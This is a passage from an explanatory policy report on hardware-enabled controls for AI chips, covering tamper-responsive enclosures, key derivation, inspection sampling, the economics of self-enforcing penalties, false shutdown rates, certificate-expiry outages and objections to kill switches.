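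The device computes its key from measurements of the tracks. It does not store the key while it is off, so a thief cannot copy it then and no alarm is needed. A drill hole 0.3 millimeters wide destroys two of the tracks, which changes the next measurement, and the key computed from it no longer unlocks anything.

Heat also changes the measurements from which the device derives its key. Garb and colleagues in Munich analyzed measurements from 115 flat covers that work on the same principle. The values varied from cover to cover with a standard deviation of 2,241 units, and heating a cover from 20 to 60 °C shifted most of its values by up to 700 units and some by as much as 1,500. A device that lost its key whenever it warmed up would be useless, so it needs an error-correcting code that recovers the original key from slightly wrong measurements. But the same code can also correct the errors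 that a drill causes. Garb and colleagues designed a code that corrects the effects of heat while leaving enough of the drill's damage uncorrected. In simulations, an attacker still needed the equivalent of about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses to find the key. The team measured covers only up to 60 °C, and an enclosure around an AI chip under heavy load could get hotter.

A PUF gives weaker protection once the device is running, because the key is then in working memory. Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in closer to milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a combination in which the measuring circuit derives the key at start-up, then monitors continuously and deletes the key if anything changes.

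Battery-powered sensors can blow fuses in a chip even while it is sitting in a crate. A PUF can only withhold information, so a chip that relies on one is still vulnerable if whatever the key was protecting leaks.

### Why AI chips are harder to enclose

A key-storage module runs cool and exchanges modest amounts of data, so a manufacturer can seal it almost completely. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns even smaller devices, such as smart cards. By contrast, Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of it has to escape through the enclosure meant to keep tools out.

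Petrie and colleagues made a rough calculation for a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimeters, cooled through a copper wall two centimeters thick. The temperature difference across the wall is the power times the thickness, divided by the area times copper's thermal conductivity:

(700 × 0.02) ÷ (0.00082 × 401) ≈ 42.6 °C.

If the cooling system holds the outside at 20 °C, the chip runs at just over 62 °C, which is acceptable. However, this calculation covers only solid copper. A sensor mesh also needs insulating layers, and the plastic in the Munich envelope conducts heat far less well than copper. The mesh would have to be extremely thin where the heat comes out, or the heat would need another route.

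Air blown through a metal foam could cool the enclosure. The foam would leave no straight path for a tool, and radio sensors would check that it had kept its shape. Alternatively, a sealed loop of liquid inside the enclosure could pass heat to a second loop outside. Petrie and Aarne consider both methods feasible, but engineers still have to work out the thermal details for particular designs.

The power supply and data cables also have to cross the enclosure's boundary. Attackers can induce errors in a chip by disturbing its supply voltage, so the enclosure has to filter or monitor the incoming power. They could also read or alter any data that leaves the enclosure unencrypted. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring chips and about 3,000 with its own memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic with neighboring chips would take the equivalent of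 about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the memory traffic about 11 percent, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure.

Sealed enclosures also make repairs harder. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and the company traced 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Opening an enclosure to replace a part would trigger the tamper response unless technicians had a way to suspend it, which an attacker would want to exploit. If each enclosure holds one chip, technicians can replace the whole unit without opening it. An enclosure around a full rack of 72 chips would be quicker to design because it needs less tailoring to the chip, but a single breach would expose all 72. The rack would also need spare chips to keep working as some failed.

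### What certified devices have achieved

The best evidence that tamper responses work comes from devices certified under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Its highest grade, level 4, covers enclosures that detect physical attacks and respond to them. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no publicly known break of these devices, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model.

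This record is encouraging evidence that a device can detect an intrusion and erase its secrets, but it provides much less evidence that a device can disable itself. These modules are built to protect keys, so erasing the keys is enough even if all the circuits still work. A flexHEG device has to make an expensive processor useless to an owner who may not care about its secrets.

The absence of a public break also doesn't show how the devices would fare against a government. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could compromise the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could and that the open question was the cost per device. That cost matters more for AI chips than for key storage, where a thief may need to break only one device. If breaking one enclosure takes a laboratory several weeks and ruins many of the chips,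 a state could still steal a model's weights but would struggle to bypass the protection on 10,000 accelerators.

Petrie relies less on the casing in his design for embedded off-switches, where a secure enclosure is only one extra layer of protection.

### Testing the response on samples

A government that relies on these devices needs to know that they leave the factory matching the approved design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that inspectors take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. They would look for unexpected behavior, tamper with the devices to confirm that they disable themselves, and take detailed images of the chips to compare with the design. Inspectors could limit the most expensive steps to part of the sample. If tampering disables a device permanently, inspectors can't test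 this response on every device, because the test destroys the device.

Suppose that a saboteur slips *n* compromised devices into production and inspectors test each device with probability *p*. The chance that they test at least one of the compromised devices is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie's example has 1,000 compromised devices and a sampling rate of one in 1,000, which gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. (Their footnote describes the formula as the chance that none is sampled, but it gives the chance that at least one is.)

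The chance of detection depends heavily on the number of compromised devices. It falls to about 10 percent for a batch of 100 and rises to 95 percent for 3,000. Testing a sample suits a policy aimed at large clusters, since a saboteur who wanted 10,000 unrestricted chips would almost certainly have at least one tested. It gives little protection against someone who needs a handful of chips to extract a stolen model. To catch a batch of 1,000 with 95 percent probability, inspectors would have to test about three devices in every 1,000.

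These figures assume that inspectors always recognize a compromised device when they test one. If they recognized only half, the 63 percent would drop to 39 percent. A skilled saboteur would try to make the devices hard to recognize, for example with an enclosure that responds normally to every standard test but ignores one unusual kind of intrusion. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not arrange to buy the compromised batch.

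Sampling also can't reveal a weakness in the approved design, because every device would have it and still pass. Aarne and Petrie want security researchers to be able to obtain randomly chosen devices and try new attacks on them. For rival blocs that don't trust each other's engineers, they suggest that each side design and build its own enclosure, with one placed inside the other. They still don't expect the first generation to withstand an owner with unlimited access. They would keep a register of devices for random inspection and have each device log when it was switched off. They would also require owners to hand over failed devices for destruction, since an owner could otherwise report a chip as broken and take it to a laboratory.

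## Why an automatic penalty might be more credible than a chosen one

People who favor sealed enclosures and expiring licenses sometimes call the resulting sanctions self-enforcing, a term economists were already using in a different sense. A treaty on AI chips would probably have to be self-enforcing in both senses, but the chips can make it so in only one.

### Two meanings of "self-enforcing"

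*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) describes agreements that hold only because each party finds them worth keeping. A party stops if and only if it would gain more now by stopping than the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. No outsider judges whether there was a violation or imposes a penalty. Suppose a supplier could make an extra $50,000 by sending a customer one shipment of bad goods. The supplier has no reason to cheat if it expects future business with that customer to be worth $200,000, but it does have a reason if the customer is about to retire.

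For AI chips, "self-enforcing" means that a device carries out the penalty. The chip would stop working if its owner broke the rule, even if the owner stood to gain enormously by breaking it. In Telser's terms, this is outside enforcement, but by a component the manufacturer installed in advance.

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of treaty that illustrate the difference. In a verification-based agreement, chips only help states prove what they have been doing. Each state complies because it expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't, most likely by abandoning the limits too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden jobs.

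The first kind has to pass Telser's test, and Aarne and Petrie estimate when it would. Suppose a state values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and breaking the agreement first would give it a 75 percent chance of winning. If the present balance is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, so the state should break it. A 10 percent chance that the race ends in catastrophe lowers this to about 1.01, even if the catastrophe is no worse than losing. If the catastrophe is noticeably worse than losing, the state does better by staying in.

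The second kind has to pass the same test, but less often. A state that can make its own chips could resume producing unrestricted ones, and no device can stop it. Aarne and Petrie argue that doing so would take long enough for others to react.

The two kinds of enforcement may also interfere with each other. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite some evidence from private contracts that coercive sanctions can crowd out voluntary compliance, and explore whether the same happens between states. That evidence comes from people, and nobody has tested the effect with sanctions enforced by hardware.

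### The argument from commitment

The case for automatic penalties has four steps:

1. Punishing a violation is costly for the punisher.
2. Punishment does not undo the violation, so once it has happened the punisher would rather let it pass.
3. The potential violator knows this and doesn't take the threat seriously.
4. If the penalty follows without any further decision, the punisher's reluctance no longer matters.

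The reasoning comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which examined threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after. The threatener benefits from the threat itself, so it can be rational to give up the freedom to back down. If the other side is certain that the penalty will follow, the threatener will probably never have to impose it.

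His examples include trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, and bank vaults with time locks. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who can't open the truck. Likewise, nobody gains by bribing or threatening an export official who can't stop a tamper response.

Governments have tried to do something similar with written orders. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* describes a 1949 Norwegian directive that told officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop, issued in the government's name, as false. But officers can disobey a directive and a later government can repeal it, so it is easier to override than a fuse that blows when a sensor detects a drill.

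The first two steps are not always true. A government that expects more disputes with the same rival may punish this violation to protect its reputation, as Schelling points out. Withholding a license can also have so few drawbacks that the threat is believable even though someone has to choose to carry it out. Aarne and Petrie discuss the "missing chips problem", in which a government hides chips from inspectors by reporting them lost. If the license authority can show that it no longer licenses those chips, it can restore some confidence without accusing anyone. The only government that loses anything is one that lied, because it can no longer use its hidden cluster.

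The fourth step works only if the potential violator knows about the mechanism and believes it works. Schelling calls a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility if the other side can't see and understand it. A secret sensor might disable a stolen chip, but it would not have discouraged the theft. Testing the tamper response on sample devices therefore contributes to deterrence as well as quality control.

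Schelling also warned that many commitments only move the negotiation elsewhere. Suppose a house buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A government that hands license renewals to an international body is in a similar position, because a violator can take its case to that body instead.

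Even when a tamper response automatically destroys a chip, someone still has to decide whether to sell the owner another. If the manufacturer wants the business and its government wants to calm the dispute, the violator may pay only the price of the replacements. Keeping the violator without hardware therefore takes political will.

### Which penalties are really automatic

Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish the institution that penalizes violations of an AI agreement from the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. A tamper response combines the two, but only for the offense of tampering. In a license system they remain separate, and the chip enforces whatever the institution decides.

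The tamper response fits Schelling's argument well. He argued that a good commitment leaves the opponent the "last clear chance", a term from accident law for the final moment at which one party can still prevent a collision. The owner of a sealed chip always has that chance, since nothing happens unless someone interferes with the enclosure. The boundary is also unusually clear. Schelling observed that a tripwire often marks the ground it protects, and the wall of the enclosure does the same.

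To withhold a license after an inspection, officials have to judge the inspectors' report and decide which chips to stop licensing. Before they decide, the manufacturer may lobby to keep a large customer, the accused government may offer a partial concession, and exporters in other industries may warn of retaliation. These pressures made Iklé pessimistic about sanctions.

An owner can also try to keep each violation too small for officials to act on. Schelling called this salami tactics and gave the example of a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then starts to wade. Similarly, if a data center can't account for five chips one month and eight the next, the authority never has an obvious moment to refuse.

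Licensing does change the default. If each renewal needs approval, governments have to agree to spare a violator rather than agree to punish it. Responsibility shifts too, because an official who might have spared a suspected cheat by not signing a sanctions order would now have to sign its license.

The penalty also looks less aggressive. Schelling notes that landlords who want a tenant out do better to turn off the water than to use force. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied wishes and had said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and they withdrew. Withholding a license is the same kind of pressure and requires the same dependence, so an owner with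 plenty of unrestricted chips could ignore it.

### How automatic renewal could undo the new default

Software will have to issue nearly all the licenses for a large cluster. If it is instructed to renew every license until an official removes a chip from the list, the chips will again keep running by default, and they will no longer stop when a government fails to decide.

One remedy is to make the software's authority to issue licenses expire. Officials might have to reapprove each data center every 90 days, with software issuing weekly licenses in between. If the officials deadlocked just after an approval, the chips could run for up to 97 days, or longer with stored licenses. Another remedy is to make renewal depend on recent evidence, such as an inspection report less than a month old. An owner who turned inspectors away would then lose the licenses without anyone having to rule on the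 refusal.

Both remedies depend on officials' willingness to let the deadline pass. A routine approval every 90 days may become a formality, and an authority facing the shutdown of a major cloud company will want to grant a short extension while it investigates. A second extension would then be easier to justify than the first.

Aarne and Petrie run into the same problem with flexHEG chips, which need regular updates to keep working. In their basic scheme, a small group of major states must all sign each update, so failed negotiations could stop every chip in the system, including those of states that had done nothing wrong. To avoid this, they would let fewer of these states extend the existing version, possibly a majority or even just one. If one signature is enough, the chips keep running unless every state refuses to sign.

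A similar safeguard proposed for operating licenses would require a signature from any one of several major states. This would make arbitrary shutdowns harder, but a violator could keep its chips running if just one friendly government among them chose to dispute the evidence rather than act on it.

### What the punisher gives up

The physicist and strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic punishment, the Doomsday Machine, which would destroy the world if an enemy crossed a specified line. According to the Hudson Institute, he said a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. In a passage reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kahn accepted that the machine would maximize the chance of deterrence working, but he rejected it as "not sufficiently controllable".

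The stakes with a self-destructing chip are far smaller, but the trade-off is similar. Nobody can control the chip's response once its sensors have registered an intrusion, which makes the response inevitable but also prevents anyone from adjusting it to the circumstances.

The penalty is crudely proportionate, since an owner loses one chip for each enclosure opened. But it does not depend on motive, so a technician who opens an enclosure to look for a leak loses as much as a smuggler trying to remove the license check. The owner also gets no hearing before the chip is disabled. They can explain afterwards and may receive compensation, but that brings back the human judgment that the device was supposed to make unnecessary.

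Permanent destruction also leaves the punisher with nothing to offer. Schelling stresses that a threat works only with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" has to imply that the person who stops will be safe. A sealed chip provides this assurance fairly well before anyone tampers with it, because it keeps working as long as everyone leaves it alone. (The assurance is weaker if the sensors sometimes fire by mistake.) After the chip is destroyed, the punisher may want to make the owner admit inspectors or hand over a forbidden model. Schelling calls this compellence, as opposed to deterrence, and says that the punisher must be able to stop or reverse the pressure when the other side complies, which is impossible with a burnt-out chip.

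Licenses avoid much of this difficulty. A chip that stops for lack of a license is undamaged, and a new license restarts it. The authority can withhold licenses from one building rather than a whole country, hear the owner's case while the chips are idle, and restore them in stages as the owner complies. The loss starts small and grows with each week of refusal, which gives the owner a reason to settle early. A baseline mode could soften the penalty further by keeping some kinds of computation available whatever the authority decided. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares this mode to a bill of rights.

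But the authority can restore a license for bad reasons as well as good ones. An owner who expects it to give in after two months may decide to wait. A single mechanism therefore can't have both the full credibility of an irreversible penalty and the full bargaining value of a reversible one. It makes sense to use both kinds, reserving the irreversible penalty for physical attacks on the enclosure and using licenses for offenses that someone has to investigate.

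Automatic enforcement can also hold back the side that kept the agreement. Aarne and Petrie argue that a verification-based agreement, with retaliation left to governments, may be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. Under a verification-based agreement, a side that catches the other cheating can drop its own limits the same day. Under chip-enforced rules, its chips are still restricted and may take a long time to free, while the cheater, having prepared in secret, builds up a lead. That prospect makes cheating more attractive. The one clear exception they see is a case where breaking the rules for a few hours could cause catastrophic damage or win a decisive advantage. Retaliation would then come too late, and only a mechanism that blocked the violation itself would help. In April 2025 they did not consider such a case particularly plausible.

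## Mistaken shutdowns and what they would cost

A penalty that nobody can cancel will sometimes punish an owner who has done nothing wrong. A tamper response could destroy a chip that nobody has touched, or a license could fail to arrive because of someone else's mistake. Either event is a false trip, and the harm it does depends largely on how many chips it stops at once. A cracked sensor is an independent error, which disables only one chip. An expired certificate, a bad firmware release or an unreachable license server is a common-cause error, which can stop every chip that relies on it.

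The average number of chips lost per year doesn't show whether they fail separately or all at once. Suppose each of 100,000 chips has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The owner would lose about ten chips a year on average, and rarely more than twenty. Now suppose the chips never fail separately, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a single fault destroys them all. The expected loss is still ten chips a year, but spare chips only help in the first case.

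### One chip at a time

Nobody has yet run self-disabling AI chips in large numbers, so any false-trip rate is a guess. At 1 in 10,000 a year, a fleet of 100,000 chips loses ten. At 1 in 100, it loses 1,000, or about 20 a week. A training job on 16,000 of those chips would then lose 160 a year. Most large jobs stop when any chip fails, so this one would stop every

8,760 hours ÷ 160 ≈ 55 hours.

Large jobs already stop far more often than that. Meta's Llama 3 run, on a cluster of about this size, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, a company that manages AI clusters. That is about one every three hours. If 1 in 100 chips a year had shut down by mistake, the run would have had about 24 more interruptions.

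Meta has since published figures for larger clusters in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). A job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With 100,000 chips, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to ten minutes, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. At the higher false-trip rate, such a cluster would have one false trip and about 29 ordinary failures every 8.8 hours. At ten minutes each, the false trips would take up 167 hours a year, or 1.9 percent of the cluster's time. Meta's new method keeps most of the cluster training while one part recovers. It cuts each delay to three minutes, which would reduce the loss from false trips to 0.6 percent.

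Counting interruptions understates the harm of mistaken shutdowns, because many ordinary failures leave the chip usable, while restarting cannot revive a chip with blown fuses. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of 256 chips that put the share at 73 percent.

Permanent losses are therefore a better comparison, but the evidence on them is mixed. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s. Of 58 incidents, eight required a replacement part, and only one of those parts was a GPU. That is less than 1 percent of the GPUs, so a false-trip rate of 1 in 100 would have more than doubled the loss. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor.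 An extra 1 percent a year would be a small increase on those rates.

Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives among their design goals. They guess that operators would tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases and 5 percent if regulations require it. If false positives destroyed 1 in 100 chips a year, a fleet would lose about 5 percent of its chips over five years. If chips lose their value steadily over those years, the loss comes to about 2.5 percent of the purchase price, which by that guess operators would tolerate only under regulation. At 1 in 10,000, the loss would be 0.025 percent, and compensating the owners would be cheap.

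The lower rate, 1 false trip a year for every 10,000 chips, may be hard to reach because ordinary faults can look like tampering. The sensors in a secure enclosure monitor voltage and temperature, and a failing power supply or coolant pump disturbs both. Lablup recorded ten GPU failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 13 a year for every 100 chips. If one in 100 such failures set off the tamper response, there would be about 1 false trip a year for every 760 chips. Reaching the lower rate would require that fewer than one failure in 1,300 set it off. Meta's data suggest that heat would cause few false trips. Of the 678 interruptions its engineers classified, two came from the cooling system and one from a chip's thermal contact or sensor.

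A buyer would also struggle to check a manufacturer's claim about how often its chips shut down by mistake. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a tester would need about 30,000 chip-years without a mistaken shutdown, for example 10,000 chips running for three years. By then, the manufacturer would probably be selling a newer design.

### Why most trips could be innocent

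Even a low false-trip rate can produce more false alarms than genuine ones if tampering is rarer still. Let *t* be the share of chips that someone tampers with each year, *s* the share of those cases that the sensors catch, and *f* the false-trip rate among the other chips. The share of trips that are genuine is

*st* ÷ [*st* + *f*(1 − *t*)].

Suppose a fleet has 100,000 chips, someone tampers with one of them each year, and the sensors catch 99 percent of tampering. If 1 in 10,000 chips also trips falsely each year, the fleet has about ten false trips a year and one genuine one, so only about 9 percent of trips are genuine.

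| False-trip rate per year | False trips a year among 100,000 chips | Share of all trips that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |

Making the sensors sensitive enough to catch every intrusion would raise the share of trips that are real only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent. The false-trip rate and the owner's record matter far more. In a data center where inspectors have already found hidden equipment, perhaps one chip in 100 has been opened. There, 99 percent of trips would be real without any change to the sensors.

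Several trips close together are also stronger evidence than one, but they are not conclusive. A site with 10,000 chips and a false-trip rate of 1 in 10,000 per chip per year should see about one false trip a year. Five in a week would almost certainly not be a coincidence, but a broken cooling system could have caused all five.

A government might reasonably accept ten wrongly disabled chips for every intrusion it stops, especially if it compensates the owners. But it should not punish owners on the same evidence, because withdrawing all of an owner's licenses after any shutdown, or refusing to sell replacements, would punish ten innocent owners for every guilty one.

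A trip is still a good reason for an inspection. If a fleet of 100,000 devices had eleven trips a year, inspectors could examine every dead device for drill marks or cut conductors, although a response that burns the chip may destroy some of the evidence. If 1 in 100 devices tripped, inspectors would have to examine about 1,000, nearly all of which nobody had tampered with. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper-evident assurance, like that of nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This would suit a device with unreliable sensors, because a false trip would lead to an inspection instead of destroying a chip.

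False trips also give a violator an excuse. If an owner expects ten a year, reporting fifteen is unremarkable, because chance alone produces fifteen or more about one year in twelve. But the extra five could be chips that engineers used to practice opening the enclosure. Governments that would rather not act would have a plausible reason to accept the owner's explanation, which would bring back the dispute over evidence that automatic enforcement was supposed to avoid.

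### When every chip stops together

Operating licenses make all the chips in a fleet depend on the same firmware, the same public key and possibly the same license server. Petrie considers an attacker deleting every copy of the signing keys, but a fire or a botched backup could also destroy them. Nobody could then issue another license, and no update could substitute new keys because his design hardwires the matching public keys into the circuit. He therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places.

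A firmware bug would be easier to repair, though still harder than on an ordinary computer. Administrators usually fix a bad update by reinstalling the previous version, but a licensed chip's protection against older firmware blocks this. The manufacturer would have to sign the old code again under a higher version number. In a mild example from Meta's cluster, a fatal bug in shared firmware put solid-state drives into a read-only state, and monitoring software removed the affected servers as it found them. If the bug had taken effect on a fixed date, too few healthy servers might have been left to continue.

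A digital certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular device or organization, and it normally has an expiry date. Three outages show what can happen when an important certificate expires.

| System | What expired | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2 mobile network, December 2018 | A certificate built into Ericsson's software | Data services for 25 million direct customers, with some disruption to calls and texts | Almost 23 hours |
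| Cisco vEdge routers, May 2023 | A root certificate | Control connections on five router models | Until repair; restarted routers needed special access |
| Google Chromecast, March 2025 | The certificate vouching for keys installed at the factory | Casting on two older models | At least four days; about ten if the owner had reset the device |

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports in *O2 network outage* (2019) that the failure began at 4:30 in the morning. O2's incident team was working within 20 minutes, but the team and Ericsson needed about 12 hours to find a fix. They then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. O2's tests of new software had not caught the problem because O2 didn't know the certificate was there, and Ofcom concluded that the company had taken all appropriate steps. The same could happen to a careful data center operator whose chips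 contain a certificate that only the manufacturer knows about.

The effects spread well beyond O2's customers. Daffron and Quantrill (2018) report in *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* that the outage affected people in more than 11 countries. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) lists users of Japan's SoftBank network, London's transport timetables and some National Health Service hospital trusts among those affected.

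The Chromecast failure is closer to what might happen to AI chips. TweakTown's *Google responds to global Chromecast outage with 'don't do this' warning* explains that each device has its own key pair from the factory and a certificate identifying it as genuine. On March 9, 2025, apps rejected genuine devices as "untrusted" because a certificate used to verify them had expired. A license authority that relied on attestation could reject a whole generation of chips in the same way. According to CyberInsider, devices had to be online to receive Google's repair, and Google warned owners that a factory reset could make recovery harder. 9to5Google's *Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* reports that Google released new firmware around March 14 and followed on March 19 with the app update that reset devices needed.

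Restarting the routers also made things worse. Cisco said a router could keep passing traffic after the certificate expired until a grace timer ran out, but if someone restarted it, the timer reset and the router couldn't reconnect. An engineer then had to reach it through a separate connection and set its clock back to a date before the expiry. A licensed AI chip could not safely allow that repair, because an owner could use it to keep running the chip on an expired license.

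Designers could avoid part of this problem by letting licenses expire but not identities. Cisco has changed some of its networking software to accept expired device certificates that are otherwise valid. A license authority could do the same, since a chip's identity doesn't change with age, but it would then need another way to reject stolen identity keys.

A day-long outage would waste more computing time than many separate false trips. If 100,000 chips stand idle for 23 hours, the owner loses about 262 chip-years. Ten false trips that each destroy a chip halfway through its five-year life would lose only 25. But the idle chips work again the next day. If the same fault had set off every chip's tamper response, the owner would have lost 250,000 chip-years, and no manufacturer keeps 100,000 replacements in stock.

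### What the remedies cost

Chips could keep working for a grace period after their license runs out. Nvidia does this with software that lets virtual machines use its chips. According to Nvidia's guide, a machine that starts without a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes and then slows down. After 24 hours, CUDA, the software layer that most AI programs need, stops. A licensed machine that loses contact with the license server also gets a grace period, and Nvidia says full capability returns as soon as a valid license arrives.

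A one-day grace period would barely have covered the O2 outage, and a two-week one would have covered the Chromecast outage. However, a chip stops receiving licenses whether the server has failed or the authority has refused to issue them, so violators get the same extra time. In two weeks, 100,000 H100s could perform nearly five times the training computation that the EU sets as its threshold for systemic risk. Petrie therefore suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers in reserve. A backup server would also shorten the grace period that honest owners need, but if it had its own signing key, thieves would have another key to steal.

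Staggering renewals and firmware releases would limit how many chips an error reaches before someone notices. If a release goes first to 1 percent of chips, a fatal bug stops 1,000 out of 100,000. However, staggering would also delay urgent security fixes for the remaining chips.

Baseline mode keeps some computing available however long the outage lasts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests two forms. The chip could allow any work in a cluster too small to be dangerous, if it can verify that the cluster has little bandwidth to the outside. Or authorities could sign particular workloads as safe, such as common simulations or a specific AI model with its safeguards in place. Most chips that only run finished models might then never need a license, and a failure of the license server would mainly interrupt development.

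Violators could use their chips for whatever baseline mode allows. If it capped each chip at 1 percent of normal performance, 100,000 unlicensed chips would still do the work of 1,000. A limit on cluster size would hamper training, but not running many separate copies of a finished model. Signed workloads carry a different risk, because approval can't be revoked and people may discover only years later that a model is dangerous.

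The most valuable change to tamper responses would be to lock the chip instead of destroying it. A chip locked by erasing its keys could go back to the manufacturer, which would inspect it and install new ones. Recovering from a fleet-wide error this way would take weeks of work, but the chips would survive. However, an attacker would also have intact circuits to experiment on and could try to trick the manufacturer into restoring a compromised chip. A compromise would be to lock the chip after one abnormal reading and destroy it only if a different kind of sensor also gives an abnormal reading. That would prevent most losses from single faulty sensors, but an attacker could avoid destruction by fooling only one of the two sensors.

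For isolated data centers, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so that licenses can enter without anything leaking out. This works for licenses that the authority can write in advance, but not for Petrie's embedded security blocks, because each block must first send out a fresh random number. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, those numbers total 16 gigabytes per round of licenses.

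The blocks also lose their allowance whenever the power goes off. If a courier needs a day to carry the numbers out and the licenses back, a one-second power cut stops an isolated data center for a day. With the firmware design, the operator could store a few licenses and restart at once, but those licenses would delay the effect of a refusal for as long as they last, at the sites the authority can observe least.

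Exempting hospitals and power grids would be difficult. The exemption would have to apply to particular chips, but a hospital may rent computing from a cloud company whose chips also serve other customers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that the hardware cannot verify who benefits from a job. Aarne and Petrie leave open whether the rules should depend on a chip's intended use or user. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers shutdowns that unplug a whole data center, and advises against housing AI chips with other important computing. That separation would also help with remote disabling, since a hospital whose essential systems run on ordinary processors would not depend on an AI chip's license.

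Exempt chips would also attract smugglers. If governments exempted 1 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, about 200,000 would work without a license, enough for two very large clusters. A safer option is to give essential services year-long licenses and allow their chips to work only in small groups. An error at the license authority would then probably be fixed before it affected these services, but a thief could use a stolen chip for up to a year.

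## Deliberate misuse of the off-switch and control of the keys

Anything that can stop a fleet of chips by accident could also be used to stop it on purpose, and an opponent would pick the worst moment for the owner. Misuse could take four forms, which differ in who could carry them out and what the owner would lose.

| Misuse | Who could do it | Effect on the chips | Can the owner recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
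| Withholding renewal as leverage | The license authority | The targeted chips stop | Yes, if the authority relents |
| Stealing the license keys | An outside thief or an insider | Any chip can run, including smuggled ones | The owner loses nothing, but the sanction fails |
| Destroying the keys or blocking renewals | A saboteur | Every chip that depends on them stops | Only if a spare key survives or someone restores the connection |
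| Setting off tamper responses | Someone who can disturb a rival's machines | The affected chips lock or destroy themselves | Not if the damage is permanent |

A thief who wanted to shut down a rival's chips could do little with stolen license keys. Under a deadman's switch, a signature only gives permission, so the thief could keep chips running but not stop them. The manufacturer's firmware key is more dangerous, because a thief could use it to sign firmware that stops chips from running. But that key already exists for today's chips, whether or not an off-switch is added.

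### The case against building one

The best-known objection comes from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* appeared in August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators had questioned the company about its H20 chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. He argues that good security layers several defenses so that no single flaw can bring down a system, whereas a kill switch deliberately creates a single point of failure. Owners could not remove it, and hostile hackers would look for it. The damage could spread well beyond AI, because Nvidia's processors also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems.

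Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature, which the user controls. The argument about the dealer is better than the one about hackers, because the owner would depend on someone else's decisions even if nobody ever broke into the system.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, had applied the same argument to governments in 2024, in response to the RAND and CNAS reports. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, he warned that foreign customers would fear that the United States would unilaterally shut down their computing clusters, and that even close allies might find such chips hard to accept. He pointed out that American officials were themselves worried that China might remotely disable connected cars and port cranes in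 the United States. He argued that export controls were already sending foreign competitors revenue that could have paid for American research, and that kill switches would make American chips even less competitive.

Together, these objections make a strong case against the off-switch. It gives a few keyholders power over a very large number of machines. Thieves and saboteurs will try hard to get the keys, and even if they fail, the rightful holders can use them for purposes that nobody agreed to. Buyers who anticipate this will look for other suppliers, and the buyers with the most reason to expect a shutdown will do so first. The switch could then end up mainly in the chips of customers who were never a threat.

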